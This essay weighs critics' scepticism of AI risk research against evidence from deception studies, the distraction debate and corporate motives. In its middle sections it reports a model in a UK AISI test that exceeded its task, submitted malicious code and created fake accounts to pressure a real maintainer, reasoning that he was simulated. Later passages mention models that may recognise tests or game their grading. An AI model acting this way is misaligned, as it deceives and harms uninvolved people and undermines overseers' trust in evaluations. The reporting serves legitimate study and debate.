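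Bender has nothing against fan fiction. She had been calling these works bad fan fiction, but decided that as an outsider to the fandom she could not judge their quality. She now prefers "dishonest or disguised fan fiction", because the authors present the works as science or policy advice.

The two adjectives don't fit together well. A writer is dishonest only if she knows she is writing fiction, and Bender thinks the *AI 2027* writers are probably too deep in their fandom to notice. "Disguised" is easier to defend, but it fits a scenario better than it fits an experiment. The DeepMind team may have chosen its questions because of Bostrom's imagined world, but the participants in its experiment were real and could have kept their bonuses. This is Bender's argument, and Alkhatib does not make it in the episode.

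### Deception, intent and the chair

The DeepMind team wrote about a model's ability to manipulate people's beliefs. Alkhatib objected that deception requires intent, and that a language model is only a statistical model of words. A search for "best camera Reddit", he said, returns pages from Reddit because they contain the word, not because the search engine has understood what the user wants. In his view, a chatbot told to be dishonest would not understand the instruction either.

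This objection to the 2024 tests mainly concerns the team's wording. In a task called "web of lies", people answered quiz questions with help from a chatbot that the researchers had told either to be honest or to defend the wrong answer. The researchers supplied the intent and measured how far the text shifted people's beliefs. A swindler who uses a chatbot also supplies the intent, so the chatbot doesn't need any of its own.

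Alkhatib's best-known image from the episode concerns the team's advice to stay alert although it had found little.

Alkhatib imagined asking Bender whether her chair had woken up and started eating her. When she said it had not, he would tell her to keep an eye on it. He would then have invented a danger and taken credit for protecting her from it.

The comparison was already weak in 2024. A chair cannot eat anyone, but language models could write persuasive text, and developers were connecting them to software that let them send messages and run programs. Researchers could test whether such a system would ever mislead someone without being told to.

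In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted.

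The incident shows that a language model with access to tools can, without being asked, set up false identities to influence a real person. This doesn't fix any weakness in the 2024 study, which concerned a much older model, but it makes looking for such behaviour seem reasonable.

The AISI test also supports Alkhatib on context, since an account of only the model's intentions would leave out the people who designed the test. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the usual cyber safeguards. According to Cyber Daily, it had also set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, which AISI said pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes AISI's admission that its design choices "enabled the behaviour" to some degree.

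Intent is harder to establish, because the model had described its targets as simulated and might have made an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation at AISI. They returned the model to a point just before the attack and edited the summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They used a simulator in place of the internet. Even with 16 such edits, the model continued the attack in every run they observed. When they asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped the attack in all but three of 25 runs.

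A simple factual mistake does not explain those results. The researchers also found that the model's bad arguments all favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would allow the model to carry on. For instance, it inferred from a file meant for AI coding assistants that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured finishing tasks. They add that their evidence for the cause is indirect, and that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its actions.

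Someone who believes that models have intentions can read this as a model pursuing a goal and making excuses for it. Alkhatib could read the same gap between answers and actions as support for his view, since a system that says an attack would hurt someone and then attacks may hold no belief about the matter. The maintainer would have faced the same fake accounts under either reading. Anthropic reports that its analyses of the model's internal workings indicate it "is aware" when such actions are transgressive. That counts against the idea that the model's answers and actions are unconnected, but "aware" may mean only that the network represents the difference, not that it understands it as a person would.

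Alkhatib's chair joke was partly a complaint about researchers who find nothing and stay worried, and that complaint still has some force. In a later set of 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, while a newer Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, never did. They would not conclude that the newer model was better behaved, because it might have recognised the test. A critic could fairly ask what result would reassure them. But there is evidence for their doubt. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often.

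## Whether hype and extinction warnings distract from present harms and serve companies

Alkhatib doubted that DeepMind's researchers had found a danger, and he suspected that somebody profited from their warnings. Many critics of AI share that suspicion, which combines three claims: that companies exaggerate what AI can do, that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now, and that both make the companies more powerful. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a firm might exaggerate its product without distracting anyone, and a sincere, accurate warning might still enrich the firm that issued it.

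Alkhatib has said a little about each claim. The few dated remarks on extinction risk that are clearly his come from 2024, in *Destroy AI*, *Defining AI* and the podcast with Bender rather than in social media posts.

### What companies say AI can do

In the closing news segment of Bender and Hanna's episode, Bender mentioned that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had promised that the next ChatGPT would have "PhD-level" intelligence. Alkhatib called this "obviously totally wrong".

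His answer now looks wrong as a judgement of where models were heading. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two similar quantities computed from a square table of numbers. Mathematicians can compute the determinant in a number of steps that grows moderately with the size of the table, and the proofs establish that no such method exists for the permanent. Very few people with PhDs ever prove anything comparable. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in a November 2026 post titled "VP ≠ VNP", called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

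Murati's promise may still have been hype when she made it in June 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI could test the product she was describing, and a forecast can come true even if there was no evidence for it at the time. But Alkhatib had no better evidence for his confidence that she was wrong.

Alkhatib's other objection to "PhD-level", which applies however good the models are, was that the phrase assumes intelligence comes in ranked levels, an idea he traced to eugenics. Bender had just shown a chart of Anthropic's test results, with "graduate level reasoning" at the top and primary-school mathematics near the bottom. Alkhatib compared such claims to three-card monte, a street swindle in which a spectator, pleased at having spotted the card trick, fails to notice someone picking his pocket. Similarly, listeners who enjoy refuting the claim may accept the ranking of intelligence it assumes.

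Later models give Alkhatib some support, because their abilities are too uneven for a single school grade to describe. Anthropic released one of the VP ≠ VNP proofs, yet its Mythos 5 model mistook a programmer for an AI because of a file meant for coding assistants. The charge of eugenics is harder to sustain against the chart itself, which ranks exam questions by difficulty and does not measure people's worth.

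Alkhatib's remarks on weapons depend much more on models being weak. He said a language model would be no more use to a bomb-maker than any book on the subject. But current models can answer questions about a step that went wrong, which a book cannot do. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, warn that models might give step-by-step instructions for biological weapons while the equipment for making genes gets cheaper. They also cite researchers who easily got a drug-design AI system to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. Alkhatib's doubt holds up better for nuclear weapons, because the hardest part is obtaining enriched uranium or plutonium.

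Two other exchanges in the segment remain just as relevant. Murati said that some creative jobs that AI eliminates perhaps should never have existed, and Alkhatib replied that he didn't want anyone at OpenAI deciding that. His reply matters more as models become able to do more of those jobs. Bender also mentioned an audit of ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire and alerts the police. In New York, 87% of the alerts that officers responded to were false alarms. AI's progress in mathematics doesn't help ShotSpotter tell gunshots from fireworks, so a company can still oversell a poor product even though the best models have surpassed what critics expected.

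### Headlines about extinction and public concern

The distraction claim holds that attention to extinction risk reduces attention to the harms AI does now. Critics usually blame the people who issue the warnings. Alkhatib calls them "grifters and con artists" in *Destroy AI*, but he mainly blames the research conferences that let them in. He thinks these conferences "welcomed the nonsense" to escape the anguish of facing a genocide (he does not name it) for which he thinks researchers share responsibility. On this account, researchers already wanted to look away and would find another distraction if the warnings stopped. He also faults researchers on the podcast, where he complains that half the papers at CHI merely added language models to an existing topic.

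The label "grifters" is unfair to many people who give a probability of doom, an estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe such as extinction. In one survey, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of such an outcome at 5% if AI reached human-level intelligence, and respondents weren't selling anything by answering. Alkhatib has better grounds for doubting the estimates themselves. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports estimates of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more, but nobody can build a track record of predicting extinction.

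The best test of the distraction claim on ordinary people is Hoes and Gilardi's (2025) *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 British. One group read five news headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

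The table gives the average change in ratings among people who read the extinction headlines, compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, since testing many hypotheses will produce some false positives by chance.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
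|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, the last three rows should show drops. The only drop is 0.42, in how much participants thought present harms would matter. It narrowly missed significance after the correction (adjusted p = 0.051), and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Participants in that study also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read.

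These results are strong evidence against the idea that a few alarming articles make people forget about discrimination or job losses. They are weaker evidence about the effects of sustained alarm. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, posted his resignation with a warning about extinction, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 100 million views within days. A nearly identical post by Jan Leike on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Nobody has measured how weeks of such coverage affect concern about other harms.

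The ratings also did not make participants choose between the two kinds of risk, so a participant could give both a nine out of ten. Grant money and parliamentary time are limited, however, and whatever goes to one issue is unavailable for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

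### Research, funding and legislation

Conference papers provide the most direct evidence about research. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading conferences from 2020 to 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%, or from roughly 35 a year to nearly 1,300, and overtook ethics papers. But the share of ethics papers stayed at about 5% to 7% while the conferences nearly tripled in size, so the number of ethics papers also grew, though by less than the number of safety papers.

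Defenders of the distraction claim could answer that ethics research might otherwise have grown faster. Silva also found that only 11% of safety papers mentioned direct harm to society, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and that only eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. The models processed only titles and abstracts, so they would have missed harms that appeared only in the body of a paper. Silva's definition of safety includes chatbot misuse and research on how models work, so much of the growth in safety research may have little to do with extinction.

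The same data bear on Alkhatib's complaint about research venues. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, 55% appeared at FAccT and two smaller ethics conferences, which together published only 2.5% of all the papers. These conferences had evidently not abandoned that difficult subject. Alkhatib was angriest about the silence on war, but Silva did not count papers about war and did not include CHI.

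AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work apart. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped who co-wrote papers with whom and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the fields. This makes it less likely that AI safety grew by recruiting ethics researchers, although the two fields still compete for grants and jobs.

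There is less evidence about money. Swoboda and colleagues point to continued funding for AI ethics organisations, while AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions, says longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources". Neither shows that a funder moved money from one cause to the other. The effective altruist grants that Shazeda Ahmed described are better evidence of this, but the professors who took them might not have worked on discrimination or surveillance otherwise.

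Swoboda and colleagues argued in early 2025 that politicians were still paying attention to present harms. They noted that California's governor had signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because it ignored smaller, specialised models. They also cited President Biden's executive order, which covered bias, fraud and job losses. That evidence is weaker now that Trump has revoked the order and California and New York have adopted laws for the largest models. But fear of extinction hardly explains Trump's decision, and the EU's AI law also covers ordinary uses such as hiring.

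The companies' own safety frameworks, which list the dangers that require a company to act, are a clearer case of narrowed attention. Silva reports that these frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most, except NVIDIA's and Cohere's, contain no trigger for racial discrimination. A model could therefore disadvantage Black job applicants on a large scale without setting off its developer's safety procedures. It is impossible to tell from the documents whether the companies would have written stronger rules on discrimination if nobody had worried about extinction.

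*Nature* argued in 2023 that people should stop talking about AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk asked in reply why people shouldn't care about both, and about the connections between them. Many safety advocates do care about both, but Silva quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said in 2023 that once humanity is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". An official who reasoned that way would have little reason to spend as much time on present harms as on extinction risk.

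Critics can also call campaigns against present harms a distraction. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, call local opposition to data centres legitimate but worry that it obscures the larger problem of AI companies' wealth and political influence. Alkhatib had wanted DeepMind to study data centres' use of power and water, among other subjects. If any campaign can be a distraction from another, people who make the accusation need evidence of what others stopped doing as a result.

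### Who gains from the warnings

Alkhatib's remarks on corporate power are brief. He called the weapons section of the DeepMind study "the fundraising thing", but offered no evidence that Google was seeking defence money. He also asked what political project the study advanced. He has not explained in detail how a company profits from warning of extinction.

Others have suggested several ways that extinction warnings could serve AI companies. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which could attract investors. Executives who warn of danger may get to advise on the rules, and they can look responsible while their products do harm. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, find little support for the claims about investment and policy influence. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they consider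 ChatGPT's success a simpler explanation than extinction warnings. They add that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy discussions in their day by playing down the risks.

Some AI executives also argue that extinction warnings distract from present harms. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of speculative predictions. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, also criticised the focus on existential risk. AI companies can therefore use the distraction claim as easily as an extinction warning, so a speaker's financial interest is a poor guide to which is right.

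Anthropic is the strongest case for Alkhatib's suspicion. Its chief executive signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and in November 2026, the Associated Press reported, the company made the largest stock market debut on record and ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion. Coxon's post had not put investors off. The debut shows that a company can predict disaster from its own industry with little apparent harm to its business. It doesn't show that the warnings brought in the money, because investors also had revenue and capable models to consider.

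In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that a catastrophe was imminent. It would also have required no licence for outside evaluators and overridden some state laws. This is close to what critics had predicted, that a firm would use its reputation for caution to write lenient rules for itself. But the company's opponents included people who fear extinction. The Next Web reported that month that safety advocates attacked the bill as weaker than the main proposal already before Congress, and that Anthropic promised to revise the wording on state laws.

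METR was similarly critical that month when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR thought the claim was probably correct, mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage. But it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and suspected that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could still quote the overall verdict to reassure regulators, so even a critical review may help the company it criticises. That is a reason to give evaluators more power over companies, which the leaked bill would not have done.

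### Allies and opponents

Timnit Gebru makes the case about motives more fully than Alkhatib does. She has described extinction talk as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. She and Émile Torres also traced its intellectual history to a group of movements they call TESCREAL (transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism). In Silva's summary of their argument, these movements inherited ideas about IQ from the eugenicists of a century ago. They promise that superintelligent machines will build a paradise but fear that such machines could cause an apocalypse, and this fear makes their members want to build the machines first.

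Alkhatib shares Gebru's dislike of ranked intelligence and her suspicion of effective altruists. But his definition of AI as a project that takes authority from individuals does not require its builders to hold the beliefs that he and Gebru criticize. A hospital manager who has never heard of longtermism can carry out that project by buying software. This makes his account easier to apply to ordinary institutions. It also avoids a weakness in Gebru's account, since tracing an idea to disreputable origins doesn't show whether a particular model can escape its developers' control.

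Bender and Hanna are closer to Alkhatib in tone. Their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, treats "AI" as a marketing term and groups people who predict utopia with people who predict doom, because both assume the technology is enormously powerful. They recommend ridicule and refusal, and describe how employers use the promise of AI to make jobs worse. Alkhatib agrees with nearly all of this but goes further by making a moral case for sabotage. The proofs of 2026 pose a problem for the part of the book's argument that relies on what language models cannot do, and an equal problem for what he said on the podcast. They pose much less of a problem for his definition, under which a system that works perfectly can still take power away from people.

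AlgorithmWatch (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but does not want the debate to focus solely on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. It argues that today's highly capable models already urgently need governance. Like Alkhatib, it thinks Silicon Valley favours longtermism because the two suit each other. Unlike him, it wants to govern AI, and it accepts that people can study distant risks with evidence and in good faith.

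The views of Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, are much further from Alkhatib's. According to Forbes Australia, he told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Alkhatib might recognise this problem from YouTube's classifier, where a crude measure also replaced what it was supposed to measure.

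Alkhatib and Christiano disagree about who ends up in control. Alkhatib expects AI to move authority to companies and states, which presumes that they can control what they build. Christiano thinks they may soon lose that control. If Christiano is right, Alkhatib has underestimated the danger, and the institutions he most distrusts would be among those losing power.
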